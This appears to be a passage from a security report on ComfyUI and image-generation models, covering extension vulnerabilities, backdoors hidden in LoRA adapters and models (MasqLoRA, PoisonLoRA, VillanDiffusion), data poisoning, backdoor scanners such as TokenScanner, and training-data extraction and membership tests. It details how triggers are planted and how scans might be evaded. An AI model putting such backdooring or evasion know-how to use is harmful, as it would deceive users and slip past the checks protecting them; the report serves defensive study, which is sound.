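Antivirus software may miss it. Datadog Security Labs (2026) examined 27 related files on 29 July and found that the number of antivirus programs detecting each one ranged from zero to 29.

### Flaws in extensions and in ComfyUI itself

These attackers could often use ComfyUI as designed, because a box that runs Python code will run code from anyone. Other attacks depend on programming mistakes.

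One recent mistake was in ComfyUI-Easy-Use, an extension that packages commonly used boxes together. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a notice about it on 12 November 2026. The official Japanese record, JVN's *ComfyUIのComfyUI-Easy-Use拡張機能における認証不要のパストラバーサルの脆弱性* (2026), followed a day later. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *画像生成AI「ComfyUI」の拡張機能に欠陥 認証なしで任意のコード実行のおそれ* (2026) explains the notice in detail.

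The flaw, CVE-2026-123790, is in a function that saves a model's preview picture. The function did not check what it was copying or where. An attacker uploads a Python file to ComfyUI's folder for input pictures, then uses the preview function to copy it over the start-up file of an installed extension. When ComfyUI next restarts, it runs the attacker's code instead of the extension's. The attacker must be able to reach the server but doesn't have to log in, and the user doesn't have to do anything.

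CERT/CC couldn't reach the developer. The developer had added a fix to the working copy of the code on 29 September, but no release contained it until version 1.4.2 on 14 November, two days after the notice. The release notes list new features but don't mention the flaw, so users who relied on them would not have known the update was urgent.

An earlier report, from 27 September, describes a second way to exploit the same function, through a model file. Model files can carry a text description, and ComfyUI-Easy-Use displayed it without removing hidden commands. If a user opened the information page of a specially made model, those commands would run in the browser, overwrite an extension's start-up file and restart ComfyUI. Even a safetensors file, which holds only numbers and text, might have led to code running on the machine this way. The September fix also changed the information page,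 but the report was still open on 15 November.

ComfyUI-Manager, which people use to control what they install, has had several flaws of its own. In 2024 Snyk found that it checked an extension's address against its approved list but did not check the additional packages in the request, so an attacker could name an approved extension and add a malicious package. The security firm Doyensec found a flaw in versions before 3.31 that let an attacker copy files without logging in, and noted that ComfyUI's desktop edition includes the Manager by default.

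A third flaw, CVE-2025-67303, affects versions of the Manager before 3.38. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-67303 Detail* (2026), the official US record, the Manager kept its files where outsiders could reach them through the web interface, so a remote attacker could potentially change its configuration. That configuration includes the security level, which controls which installations the Manager allows. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-67303 (GCVE-0-2025-67303)* includes a report of attempts to use the flaw, with a stated confidence of 70%.

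ComfyUI's own code has also had problems. CISA's *ComfyUI stored XSS and path traversal vulnerabilities* (2026) lists four flaws in versions before 0.28.0, which came out in July. Two let an attacker plant a file that would run commands in the browser page of any user who opened it. The other two, which needed neither a login nor a user's help, let an attacker find out which files existed on the computer and read any that would open as a picture. CISA's record shows no known attacks using any of the four. Exposing pictures would do limited harm to most users, but it could do more to an army that kept secret photographs of vehicles on the same machine to train adapters.

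Renting ComfyUI from a service provider doesn't remove these problems. Snyk tested ComfyDeploy, which runs workflows for its customers and permits only some extensions. One permitted extension had a box that passed its input straight to eval. Snyk's researchers used it to open a reverse shell and found keys for an Amazon cloud account among the machine's settings. ComfyDeploy cancelled the keys promptly when Snyk reported the problem.

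### What these attacks could reach in an armed force

None of these accounts identifies a military victim. Pickai's operator and the miner mostly attacked servers they could reach over the internet, and the Disney employee used a personal computer. Scanners like these can't find a server on a network with no outside connection.

The mining malware would also have trouble working on a closed network. It downloads its mining programs from the internet and needs a connection to deliver the results. When it spreads through Docker and Redis, each new machine fetches the script from the attacker's server. An attacker targeting a closed network would have to pack everything into one file and decide in advance what it should do.

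Such a file could get onto a closed network with an extension. Suppose a unit wants a box that sets the pose of a vehicle. Someone finds an extension on GitHub, downloads it on a connected computer, copies it to a drive and installs it on the closed network, where ComfyUI runs it at the next start. That person may be following the approved procedure, and a virus scan may find nothing. A shared workflow could do the same if the network already had an extension with a box that runs code.

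The extension might also have a security flaw without being malicious. ComfyUI-Easy-Use 1.4.1 would have brought its flaw onto a closed network. The flaw could stay there for months, because updates arrive only when somebody carries them in. An attacker or a malicious colleague would need access to another computer on that network to exploit it. This is easier if several people share one graphics server, because ComfyUI must then accept connections from other machines. Unless it is behind a login, everyone on the network can send it workflows.

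The Disney breach is closer to the situation of the soldier with a gaming computer. That soldier may try image tools at home, where no security office approves extensions, and keep work passwords on the same computer. Stolen passwords would not open a system that also requires a smart card, but they could open messaging or cloud accounts that don't. Kramer got into thousands of Disney's channels through one such account.

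## Hidden triggers in models and adapters

The attacks described so far run a program on someone's computer. An attacker can instead tamper with the model so that it draws something the attacker has chosen when a particular word, character or phrase appears in the prompt. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor, and the input that sets it off a trigger.

A backdoor has to meet two requirements. Let $G$ be the original model, $\tilde G$ the tampered one, $p$ a prompt, $p\oplus\tau$ the same prompt with the trigger $\tau$ in it, and $p^*$ a description of the picture the attacker wants. Then

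$$\tilde G(p)\approx G(p)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde G(p\oplus\tau)\approx G(p^*).$$

The tampered model should make the attacker's picture when the trigger is present, and otherwise make the same kinds of pictures as the original. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), a paper on putting several backdoors into one model, states much the same requirements. Normal behavior without the trigger makes backdoors hard to find, because a cautious user who tries fifty ordinary prompts will get only ordinary pictures.

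### Backdoors in the text encoder and the denoiser

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) put backdoors into Stable Diffusion 1.4 by changing only its text encoder. They trained a copy of the encoder to give the same vectors as the original for ordinary prompts. When a prompt contained the trigger, the copy instead gave the vectors of a description they had chosen, and the unchanged denoiser drew that description. In their opening example, replacing a Latin "o" with a Cyrillic one in a prompt for a boat on a lake produced an image of the singer Rick Astley. The two letters look the same on a screen but have different character codes.

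Planting one backdoor took less than two minutes. A single encoder could hold 32 of them, each with its own trigger, and still score almost as high as the original on a standard image-recognition test.

Few people would type a Cyrillic letter into an English prompt by accident, but Struppek and colleagues suggested that an attacker could slip it in through a tool that improves prompts, or by circulating prompts for others to copy. A program that searches prompts for non-Latin letters would catch this trigger but miss one that was an ordinary word. The researchers also noted that a backdoor can only produce pictures the model is able to make, so it fails if the developer has kept the subject out of the training data. They also used the technique protectively, mapping words related to nudity to an empty text so that the model ignored them.

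A year later, in *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) left the text encoder unchanged and put the backdoor in the denoiser. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on captioned pictures of faces and of Pokémon so that it produced a fixed picture whenever a chosen word followed the caption. The denoiser receives only the encoder's vectors, not the words, so the trigger has to change those vectors noticeably. The invented word "mignneko" did so and worked well on both sets. "Anonymous" worked for the faces but badly for the Pokémon, because it hardly changed the vectors of those captions and the model could not distinguish captions with the trigger from those without it.

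Chou and colleagues already used a LoRA adapter for this training, although in their scenario the victim downloads a whole tampered model. Since then, according to the short history in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026), researchers have concentrated on creating backdoors with fewer resources and making them harder to notice. For example, a 2024 method called EvilEdit rewrites some of the model's weights directly and needs no training pictures.

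### How a small adapter can hold a backdoor

A tampered checkpoint is a large file, and the victim has to choose it over the developer's own copy. An adapter is small, and people expect to get adapters from strangers. Like the Dutch vehicle adapters, it adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$:

$$W'=W+\alpha BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is the whole strength, written $\alpha/r$ earlier, and the user usually sets it somewhere between 0 and 1. Suppose $W$ has four rows and four columns, so 16 numbers, and the adapter has the lowest possible rank, 1. It then holds eight numbers, for instance

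$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

When a word's vector $h$ reaches this layer, the adapter adds $\alpha B(Ah)$ to the result. $Ah$ is a single number that measures how far $h$ points in the direction stored in $A$. For an ordinary word with $h=(1,2,0,0)$, it is 0 and the adapter adds nothing. For a trigger with $h=(0,1,0,2)$, it is 2, and at full strength the adapter adds $(6,0,0,0)$, which later layers could turn into part of the attacker's picture. Real adapters never separate triggers from ordinary words this cleanly, because they change many matrices at once and the vectors of different words overlap.

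The saving is far greater on the much larger matrices of a real model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million parameters, according to *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's tests, an ordinary adapter had 11 million and a backdoored one had 28 million. At two bytes per parameter, the backdoored adapter takes up 56 megabytes. That size would not reveal the backdoor, since adapters on sharing sites often take up 2 to 200 megabytes.

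The safetensors format does not protect against backdoors. It prevents a file from calling functions, but a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers, which the image program multiplies and adds as it would those of any other adapter. A scanner that looks for hidden code will correctly report none. A digital fingerprint does not help either when the attacker made the file, because a match shows only that the download is the file the attacker published.

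A backdoor in the weights is also more limited than malicious code. It can change the images the model generates, but it cannot read a password or open a reverse shell.

### MasqLoRA

In February 2026, Lyu and colleagues at the People's Public Security University of China presented an attack called MasqLoRA. They wanted an adapter that does its advertised job well but generates the wrong image when the user adds a common adjective to the prompt. One adapter generated cars for "a photo of a car" and cats for "a photo of a cool car".

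This is hard because the vectors for "car" and "cool car" lie close together, and a small adapter can't easily be trained to treat them in completely different ways. After training on just a mixture of normal and backdoored examples, only 5.4% of the triggered prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave the attacker's subject. MasqLoRA also trains the adapter to move the trigger's vector towards that of the attacker's subject, which removes most of this difficulty. With this method, the success rate was 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL. These are averages over three subjects (a cat, a dog and a plane), with 5,000 triggered pictures for each, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged what the pictures showed.

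Backdoors in adapters for artistic styles worked less well, with success rates of 75% to 88%. The trigger was "high-quality" together with the name of the style, and the hidden output was one of six kinds of disturbing picture, such as gore or nudity. Many people add "high-quality" to their prompts out of habit, so victims would set off this backdoor themselves.

Lyu and colleagues found that ordinary pictures made with a backdoored adapter differed little from those made with a clean one, both in quality and in how well they matched their prompts. The difference grew when they loaded several backdoored adapters together. With four, the "cool car" type still succeeded 91.6% of the time and the style type 65.5%, but ordinary pictures matched their prompts noticeably worse. A user might well blame that on loading too many adapters. The study did not count how often the backdoor was triggered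 by accident.

### PoisonLoRA

*Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, June 2026) describes PoisonLoRA, an attack designed to remain effective when users change a downloaded adapter's strength, switch to another base model, or merge it with other adapters and share the result. The researchers, most of them at Zhejiang University, started from seven popular adapters on Civitai and trained the tampered versions to keep working under small changes of this kind.

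Two of the four hidden behaviours tested are triggered by an everyday word. A prompt with "sportswear" gives clothes with a Nike logo, and one with "sexy" gives a picture containing a phishing link. In the other two, a secret phrase makes an adapter that otherwise looks harmless produce sexual or bloody pictures. An attacker could sell that phrase to people who want such pictures, and the sharing site would be hosting the material without knowing it.

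| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Success with the trigger | Accidental triggering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing link | Everyday word | 86.4–97.8% | 0–2% |
| Brand logo | Everyday word | 91.2–96.4% | 0–6% |
| Sexual pictures | Secret phrase | 84.8–99.2% | 0–6% |
| Bloody pictures | Secret phrase | 90–100% | 0% |

The ranges cover five adapters for each behaviour. The last column counts only accidents beyond those of the untampered adapter, because a picture of an athlete may contain a logo even without tampering.

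Given the same small set of training pictures, the best older attack succeeded only 7.4% of the time, which is consistent with the 5.4% that Lyu and colleagues got from plain training. Adding a few bad examples to an adapter's training set is apparently not enough, and the attacker needs a method designed for the purpose. This may not hold amateurs back for long, because Lyu and colleagues said they would publish their code, although Chen and colleagues will give theirs only to verified researchers.

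The backdoor's success also depends on the strength at which the user applies the adapter. In three of the four cases, success rose from near zero at half strength to about 90% at full strength. Someone who uses a tampered adapter at low strength may therefore never see the backdoor, though the advertised style will also be weaker.

Merging could weaken the backdoor, especially when the clean adapter had more weight. Chen and colleagues merged a tampered adapter with a clean one and prompted the result with both adapters' style words, which switch on their advertised styles (sharing sites also call these trigger words). At equal weights, the phishing trigger worked 97.0% of the time, almost as often as before the merge, while the sexual one fell from 94.2% to 83.0%. When the clean adapter had 1.5 times the weight, the figures fell to 72.8% and 50.2%. The phishing trigger lost more when the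 prompt left out both style words, working 88.6% of the time before the merge, 76.0% at equal weights and 29.4% when the clean adapter had the greater weight.

In another test, the team merged a tampered adapter with clean ones in succession, at equal weights. After the fifth merge, the backdoor still appeared in every triggered picture. The merged file would carry a new name and perhaps a new author, who could be honest. Checking who made an adapter would therefore reveal little unless the author also listed the adapters merged into it.

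### The tests on Civitai and Liblib

Chen and colleagues uploaded tampered adapters to Civitai and to Liblib, a Chinese sharing site, and ran them on the sites' own image generators. They left out the sexual and bloody versions, which would have broken the sites' rules. Both sites accepted every upload. The researchers found that the sites compared files to catch reposts of other people's work, but did not examine the weights for hidden behaviour.

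The triggers worked in 94% to 100% of the pictures on four base models on Civitai, although the team had trained the adapters on only one of these. The Nike logo also appeared without its trigger in 8% to 24% of the pictures, depending on the sampler, the routine that carries out the denoising steps. The phishing link never appeared without its trigger. Chen and colleagues describe accidental triggering as near zero in the paper's summary, which understates the problem with the logo. Most users would notice a logo in a quarter of their pictures, but they might not suspect an attack, because adapters often reproduce odd details from their training pictures.

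These tests are good evidence that a tampered adapter can get onto the sites, but much weaker evidence that one would spread. The researchers kept the uploads private and deleted them afterwards, so no other user could download the files or complain about them. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the adapters would survive a later scan. They also mention a pilot in which "benign-looking variants" of popular adapters attracted more than 100 downloads within 24 hours, but those variants were presumably harmless, since the poisoned uploads stayed private. Both sites acknowledged the researchers' report without giving detailed plans for a fix.

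### Poisoned training pictures

An attacker may also use data poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Struppek and colleagues treat backdoors as a special case of this. The trigger can be a harmless prompt.

In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 2 further on hateful memes captioned "a photo of a cat". They used four memes, including Pepe the Frog and an antisemitic caricature. Afterwards, a request for a photo of a cat produced pictures that closely resembled the meme. Twenty training pictures were enough for every meme, and five were enough for some. An attacker could target a particular group by choosing a prompt its members are likely to type. Wu and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

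The simple version of the attack failed the first requirement for a backdoor, because requests for dogs, airplanes and trucks also produced the meme. The effect was stronger for subjects whose pictures from the original model looked more like its pictures of cats, so it was strongest for dogs. The attack also worsened FID, a standard quality measure that compares generated pictures with real ones and is lower when they are more alike. With the caricature, FID rose from 40.4 to 91.9.

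The researchers then added one ordinary, correctly captioned picture of a dog to the training set. The model generated dogs, airplanes and trucks correctly again, although the researchers had added no pictures of airplanes or trucks. The FID fell to 49.4, while the cat prompt still produced the meme, slightly less faithfully. An attacker can therefore easily reduce the spill-over that might warn a careful user.

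An output filter would be little help against these pictures. Stable Diffusion's checker, which detects only sexual content, does not block Pepe the Frog. The classifier by Qu and colleagues is over 90% accurate on unsafe pictures in general, but Wu and colleagues report that it was only 44% accurate on hateful memes.

In this experiment the attacker controlled the whole training process, as a dishonest contractor or the uploader of a finished model would. The result does not show that twenty bad pictures hidden among the millions in a web collection would have the same effect. Small training sets are more vulnerable because a handful of bad pictures makes up a large share of them, but they are also easier to check. The Dutch team trained each of its vehicle adapters on at most 24 photographs, and one person could look through those and their captions in a few minutes.

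In January 2024 researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free tool that lets artists poison their own pictures with changes viewers hardly notice. If a developer trains a model on enough of these pictures without permission, the model should draw the wrong things. Nightshade does not plant a hidden trigger, because it is meant to cause damage that the developer will notice, but it means that the public web contains pictures made to spoil image models.

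### Looking for a trigger that nobody knows

Most published detectors examine one prompt at a time, while the model is in use. Some look at how the denoiser responds to each word, and others compare the finished picture with the request. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) includes tests on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 as well as on 1.5 and SDXL. It covers five attacks, including MasqLoRA, and uses 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack.

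Such a detector can stop a prompt that contains the trigger. It is much less useful to someone who has downloaded an adapter and wants to know whether it is safe. That person doesn't know the trigger, and a well-made backdoor leaves no signs the detector can find when given any other prompt.

In *TOKENSCANNER*, Liu and Zhang (2026) gave two of these detectors an advantage by supplying the correct trigger for every backdoored adapter. The detectors still caught only 60% and 73% of the backdoored adapters, and they wrongly flagged 18% and 26% of the clean ones. They caught 3% and 2% of the PoisonLoRA adapters that used everyday words as triggers.

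Another approach is to train a classifier on the weights of known good and bad adapters. Chen and colleagues tested one, PEFTGuard, on adapters with hidden behaviours it had not seen in training. At its best, it caught all the bad adapters but also flagged 44% of the good ones, giving an overall accuracy of 78% on an even mix of the two.

TokenScanner, which Liu and Zhang published in September 2026, needs no examples of bad adapters. It tries every entry in the text encoder's vocabulary, about 49,000 words and pieces of words, and measures how strongly the adapter reacts to each. The idea follows from the example with $A$ and $B$. Training on a backdoor repeats the same trigger many times, and each repetition pushes the added matrix $\Delta W=BA$ a little further towards that trigger's vector. The trigger should therefore produce an unusually large reaction, even if the person running the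 scan doesn't know what it is.

For each entry $w$, the program puts the word into four neutral sentences, such as "a photo of" followed by the word, and calculates

$$S(w)=\operatorname{median}\big(\lVert\Delta W_K h_w\rVert\cdot\lVert\Delta W_V h_w\rVert\big).$$

Here $h_w$ is the word's vector, $\Delta W_K$ and $\Delta W_V$ are the adapter's changes to the two kinds of matrix through which text enters the denoiser, and the vertical bars stand for the length of a vector. The median runs over the sentences and the layers. Every adapter reacts more to some words than to others, so the program then checks whether a handful stand out:

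$$R=\frac{\text{sum of the 5 highest scores}}{\text{sum of the 20 highest scores}}$$

If all twenty scores are equal, $R$ is 0.25, and it approaches 1 as the top five grow larger relative to the rest. For adapters that change the text encoder, TokenScanner also measures how far each word's vector moves. It does not need to generate a picture, so a scan takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds once the model has loaded.

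Liu and Zhang tested it on 840 backdoored adapters, which they made with four known attacks, and on 840 popular adapters from public sharing sites.

| Attack | Part that the adapter changes | Backdoored adapters caught |
|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA, objects and styles | Text encoder and denoiser | 100% |
| PoisonLoRA, everyday word | Denoiser | 95.8% |
| PoisonLoRA, secret phrase | Denoiser | 100% |
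| VillanDiffusion | Denoiser | 80.0% |
| Rickrolling, both versions | Text encoder | 100% |

Overall it caught 96.55% of the backdoored adapters and flagged 10.95% of the clean ones. The false alarm rate largely reflects the threshold, which the researchers set so that about a tenth of 200 other clean adapters would exceed it. A higher threshold reduced false alarms to 5.24%, but it also reduced the share of backdoored adapters caught to 84.29%.

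The main results all come from the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family. The researchers also ran small tests on two newer models, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, with two triggers for each of two attacks. The method worked in every case except the password-like trigger "pass=9071", where strong reactions spread over more than 900 vocabulary entries, so the top five no longer stood out. The researchers fixed this by counting the top 1,000 instead, but they could do so because they knew what they were looking for. An attacker who has read the paper might try to produce that kind of spread on purpose. A trigger that depends on a combination of common words might also escape a scan that tries one entry at a time. The paper reports no results for FLUX or Qwen-Image, which a new user in 2026 is more likely to choose.

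### What an alarm is worth

As with the pickle scanners, most of TokenScanner's alarms would be false if bad adapters are rare, and nobody has measured how rare they are. Suppose that one adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 1,000 adapters, TokenScanner would flag the bad one with a probability of 0.9655, and along with it about

$$999\times0.1095\approx109$$

good ones. The chance that a given alarm is true is then

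$$\frac{0.9655}{0.9655+109.4}\approx0.9\%.$$

The stricter threshold cuts the false alarms to about 52 and raises the chance to only 1.6%. At the usual threshold, an organisation that deleted every flagged adapter would lose about a tenth of its good ones.

The scan is more useful for ruling adapters out. Under the same assumption, an adapter that passes has a backdoor with a probability of

$$\frac{0.001\times0.0345}{0.001\times0.0345+0.999\times0.8905}\approx0.00004,$$

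or about one in 26,000, down from one in 1,000. That holds only for attacks like the ones in the test. Against a new kind of backdoor the scan might catch far fewer, and a pass would then mean much less.

TokenScanner also lists the words with the highest scores, which makes its alarms easier to check. The real trigger, or a part of it, ranked first for 89.4% of the backdoored adapters and in the top five for 99.4%. A person could check a flagged adapter by generating a few pictures with each of its top five words. For 110 flagged adapters, that means trying 550 words, perhaps a day or two of work. This would readily expose a phishing link or a cat in place of a car. A small change, such as a slightly wrong badge on a uniform, would be easier to miss, because the person would have to know what the correct picture should contain.

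Lyu and colleagues suggest a related check for likely triggers. It measures how similar "car" and "cool car" are in the model, with and without the adapter. A clean adapter changes the similarity slightly, while in their tests a MasqLoRA adapter reduced it sharply. They tried this only on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the person checking has to guess which adjectives to test.

### Backdoors outside research

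None of these studies reports a backdoored image model in real use. The researchers made every example themselves. Wu and colleagues cite what they call a real-world incident with a language model, but that was also a demonstration. In 2023, the French security company Mithril Security altered a model to give one false fact, that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, and uploaded it to Hugging Face.

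The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none. Chen and colleagues found that Civitai and Liblib do not examine weights for hidden behaviour, and a user who gets one strange picture will probably just generate another. Even Liu and Zhang's test could have missed a real case. They treated the 840 popular public adapters as clean, and TokenScanner flagged about 92 of them, so any genuine backdoor among those would have been counted as a false alarm.

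Attackers may also have had little reason to plant backdoors in model weights. Kramer and the operators of the mining campaign got passwords and computing time by running code on other people's machines, which a backdoor in the weights cannot do. Such a backdoor would suit someone who wants to influence what the pictures show, but most criminals have easier ways to make money.

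## What models and images reveal about their users

A model that nobody has tampered with can still leak information. Its weights hold traces of its training images, and the images it generates may contain the prompt and settings used to make them. An army that trains an adapter on restricted photographs therefore has to treat both the adapter and the images generated with it as possible leaks.

### Measuring memorisation

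Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce particular training images almost exactly, and the results depend on how strictly researchers define "almost". Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, compared a generated picture $a$ with a training picture $b$ number by number, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

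Here $n$ is the number of colour values in each picture. They counted a training picture as extracted if the model produced an image within a distance of 0.15 of it. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. A new, recognisable portrait of Barack Obama did not count, because the nearest training photographs were more than 0.3 away.

Most later studies use SSCD, a network built to detect copies. It gives two versions of the same picture a score near 1, and researchers set the threshold for a copy at 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7.

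Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on 160 million pictures. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all. The same prompt normally gives a different picture every time, so if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected that the model had memorised a training picture and checked. They found 94 near-copies this way, and inspection by eye raised the count to 109. More than half were photographs of a recognisable person.

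The search found about one near-copy for every 3,200 captions, and it targeted the cases most likely to produce one. Most of the originals appeared at least 100 times in the training data. The team also tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures in the collection and recovered none. Google's unreleased model Imagen reproduced its training pictures at a higher rate, with near-copies of 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated pictures and 3 of 500 unusual ones, which had each appeared only once.

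An attacker can now recover memorised training images without their captions. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) started from an arbitrary picture, added a lot of noise, let Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it without a prompt, and repeated this up to 10,000 times. The picture kept changing until it settled on something the model had memorised. One run stayed for more than 2,000 cycles on a room with a yellow chair, a template that online shops use to display wall art.

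### Whether newer models copy less

Exact copying became much rarer with Stable Diffusion 2. One explanation, given in *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), is that the developers had removed duplicates from the training data. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) supports this with a controlled test of a small model trained on the same pictures with and without repeats. When applied repeatedly, the model kept reproducing pictures that had appeared eight or more times in its training data, while those that had appeared once faded away.

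*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) attributes the model's memorisation to its text encoder, CLIP. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads short prompts to 77 tokens by repeating the end-of-text marker. CLIP stores its summary of the whole prompt at that marker, so the denoiser receives dozens of near-copies of the summary and follows it too closely. All the memorised prompts known from earlier work had fewer than 40 tokens. Version 2.1 pads prompts differently. The second generation of Stable Diffusion memorises less, but its training data also changed, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

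Some copying remains in version 2.1, for which *Broken Memories* (2026) worked with 219 memorised prompts. Version 2 also often keeps the template of a training picture while varying the details. *MMDT* (2025), a broad safety benchmark, ranks version 2 as the worst memoriser of the models it tested. It found that models memorise concepts much more strongly than exact pixels. For example, six open models reproduced the Getty Images watermark. A model can therefore copy fewer photographs and still score badly on the benchmark.

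The evidence for current models is thinner. Kim and No wrote in May 2026 that nobody had systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorisation. *Unconsciously Forget* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did test FLUX.1 [dev] on well-known characters, films and people. GPT-4o recognised the requested subject in 78.5% of the anime pictures and 51.1% of the celebrity ones. The rate for comic characters was 48.3% with GPT-4o as the judge but 87.1% with a second AI judge, so these figures are rough. They also measure whether the subject is recognisable, as in the Obama portrait, so they do not show that FLUX copies particular photographs.

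This kind of memorisation is mostly a problem for copyright owners and the people in the pictures. A public model was trained on pictures already on the web, so the pictures it reproduces reveal nothing about the army that downloaded it.

### Recovering photographs from a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning on a small private set is riskier, because the model sees each picture many times. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, built an attack called FineXtract for this case. The attacker has the fine-tuned model and the public model it came from, and looks at how their noise estimates differ. If $\theta$ stands for the public weights and $\theta'$ for the fine-tuned ones, the simplest version of the attack generates pictures with

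$$\epsilon_q=\epsilon_{\theta'}+(w-1)\,(\epsilon_{\theta'}-\epsilon_{\theta}).$$

The bracketed term is the change made by fine-tuning on the private pictures, and a $w$ above 1 amplifies it. If the public model estimates 0.2 at some point and the fine-tuned model estimates 0.3, then $w=3$ gives 0.5. This pulls the result towards the private pictures much more strongly than in normal use. The attacker generates 50 images for each suspected training picture, groups similar ones together and keeps the most central image of each group.

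The researchers tried this on full fine-tuning with DreamBooth, which changes most of the weights, and on LoRA adapters. They counted an SSCD score above 0.7 as a strict success and a score above 0.6 as a loose one.

| Training pictures | Full fine-tuning, strict / loose | LoRA adapter, strict / loose |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 photographs of one object | 25% / 45% | 4% / 18% |
| 10 paintings by one artist | 6% / 22% | 1% / 5% |
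| Real models from Hugging Face | 13% / 38% | 2% / 11% |

The last row covers ten public models whose makers had also published the training pictures. The paper's summary gives an extraction rate of about 20% in most cases, which fits the loose count but is too high for adapters under the strict count.

In the vehicle detector study, the Dutch team trained 15 adapters on as few as 8 photographs each, 120 in total. At the table's rates for objects, an attacker with all 15 files would recover close copies of about 5 photographs and loose copies of about 22. The real numbers could be quite different, because the Dutch team used FLUX and the attack was tested mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Generating the 400 images needed to attack one adapter would take less than half an hour on a data-centre processor.

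By default, FineXtract also assumes that the attacker knows the training captions. Wu and colleagues could recover some of this information from the weights. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) uses the adapter alone to estimate the number of training pictures, which an attacker would also like to know.

Adapters leak much more if the training set contains repeats. In *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on cartoon characters and celebrity faces. Without countermeasures, the similarity between generated and training pictures of faces was 0.93 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.84 on SDXL. Removing duplicates cut these scores to 0.53 and 0.56. People who photograph vehicles often take several shots from the same spot, and these nearly identical pictures would presumably act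 as repeats.

### Testing whether a photograph was in the training set

An opponent who has a photograph may want to find out whether an army trained a model on it. Researchers call this check a membership test. A positive result could reveal that the army holds a leaked picture, or which of several sources it relies on.

Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, base theirs on captions. They add noise to the photograph and have the model estimate the noise, first with the true caption and then with a different one. Let $r$ be the error of the first estimate and $\delta$ the difference between the second estimate and the first. The test calculates

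$$v=\frac{r\cdot\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

A negative $v$ means that a small step towards the wrong caption's estimate would reduce the error. This happens more often with photographs outside the training data. For a training photograph, the model has already learned to estimate well from the true caption, so the step has less error to remove. The test averages $v$ over many captions and noise levels.

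Here is how many of the training pictures it caught when the researchers allowed 1% false alarms:

| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 416 (Pokémon) | 27.2% | 13.0% | 35.1% |
| 2,500 (COCO) | 47.8% | 16.6% | 63.1% |
| 10,000 (Flickr30k) | 45.4% | 29.6% | 71.9% |

Training on thousands of pictures did not stop the test from detecting individual ones, and SDXL, the largest of the three models, leaked the most information about them. On a model straight from its developer, which was trained on far more pictures, the test detected only 10.1% of the training pictures at a 5% false-alarm rate, about twice what guessing would achieve.

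The test works best on a short list of candidate photographs. Suppose an army trained a model on 24 photographs and an opponent checks 10,000 candidates that include them. At the lowest SDXL rate, the test would find about 8 of the 24 and wrongly flag about 100 others. If the opponent checks only 50 candidates that include the 24, the test would still find about 8 and would wrongly flag fewer than one other on average.

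These membership tests have also improved quickly. The best older method that Cha and colleagues ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4 caught no more than 7.3% on any of the three sets. An opponent who copies an adapter today can keep it until a better test is available. Hardware is not a major obstacle, since *Noise as a Probe* (2026) reports running another membership test, including the fine-tuning, on one RTX 4090 gaming card.

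### What an adapter shows about its purpose

An opponent may learn useful information from stolen adapters without recovering any photographs. Each adapter is made to draw something in particular, so a set of them would show which vehicles, places or people an army cares about. Giving the files neutral names offers little protection.

In *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) identify an adapter's subject from its file and the public base model. Like TokenScanner, the backdoor scanner described earlier, their method relies on the fact that an adapter reacts most strongly to text resembling its training captions. Their program combines words and phrases into thousands of prompts and keeps those that the adapter reacts to most. It then generates pictures from these prompts with and without the adapter. It selects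 a prompt whose pictures with the adapter are consistent, resemble those from the other good prompts and differ from the base model's.

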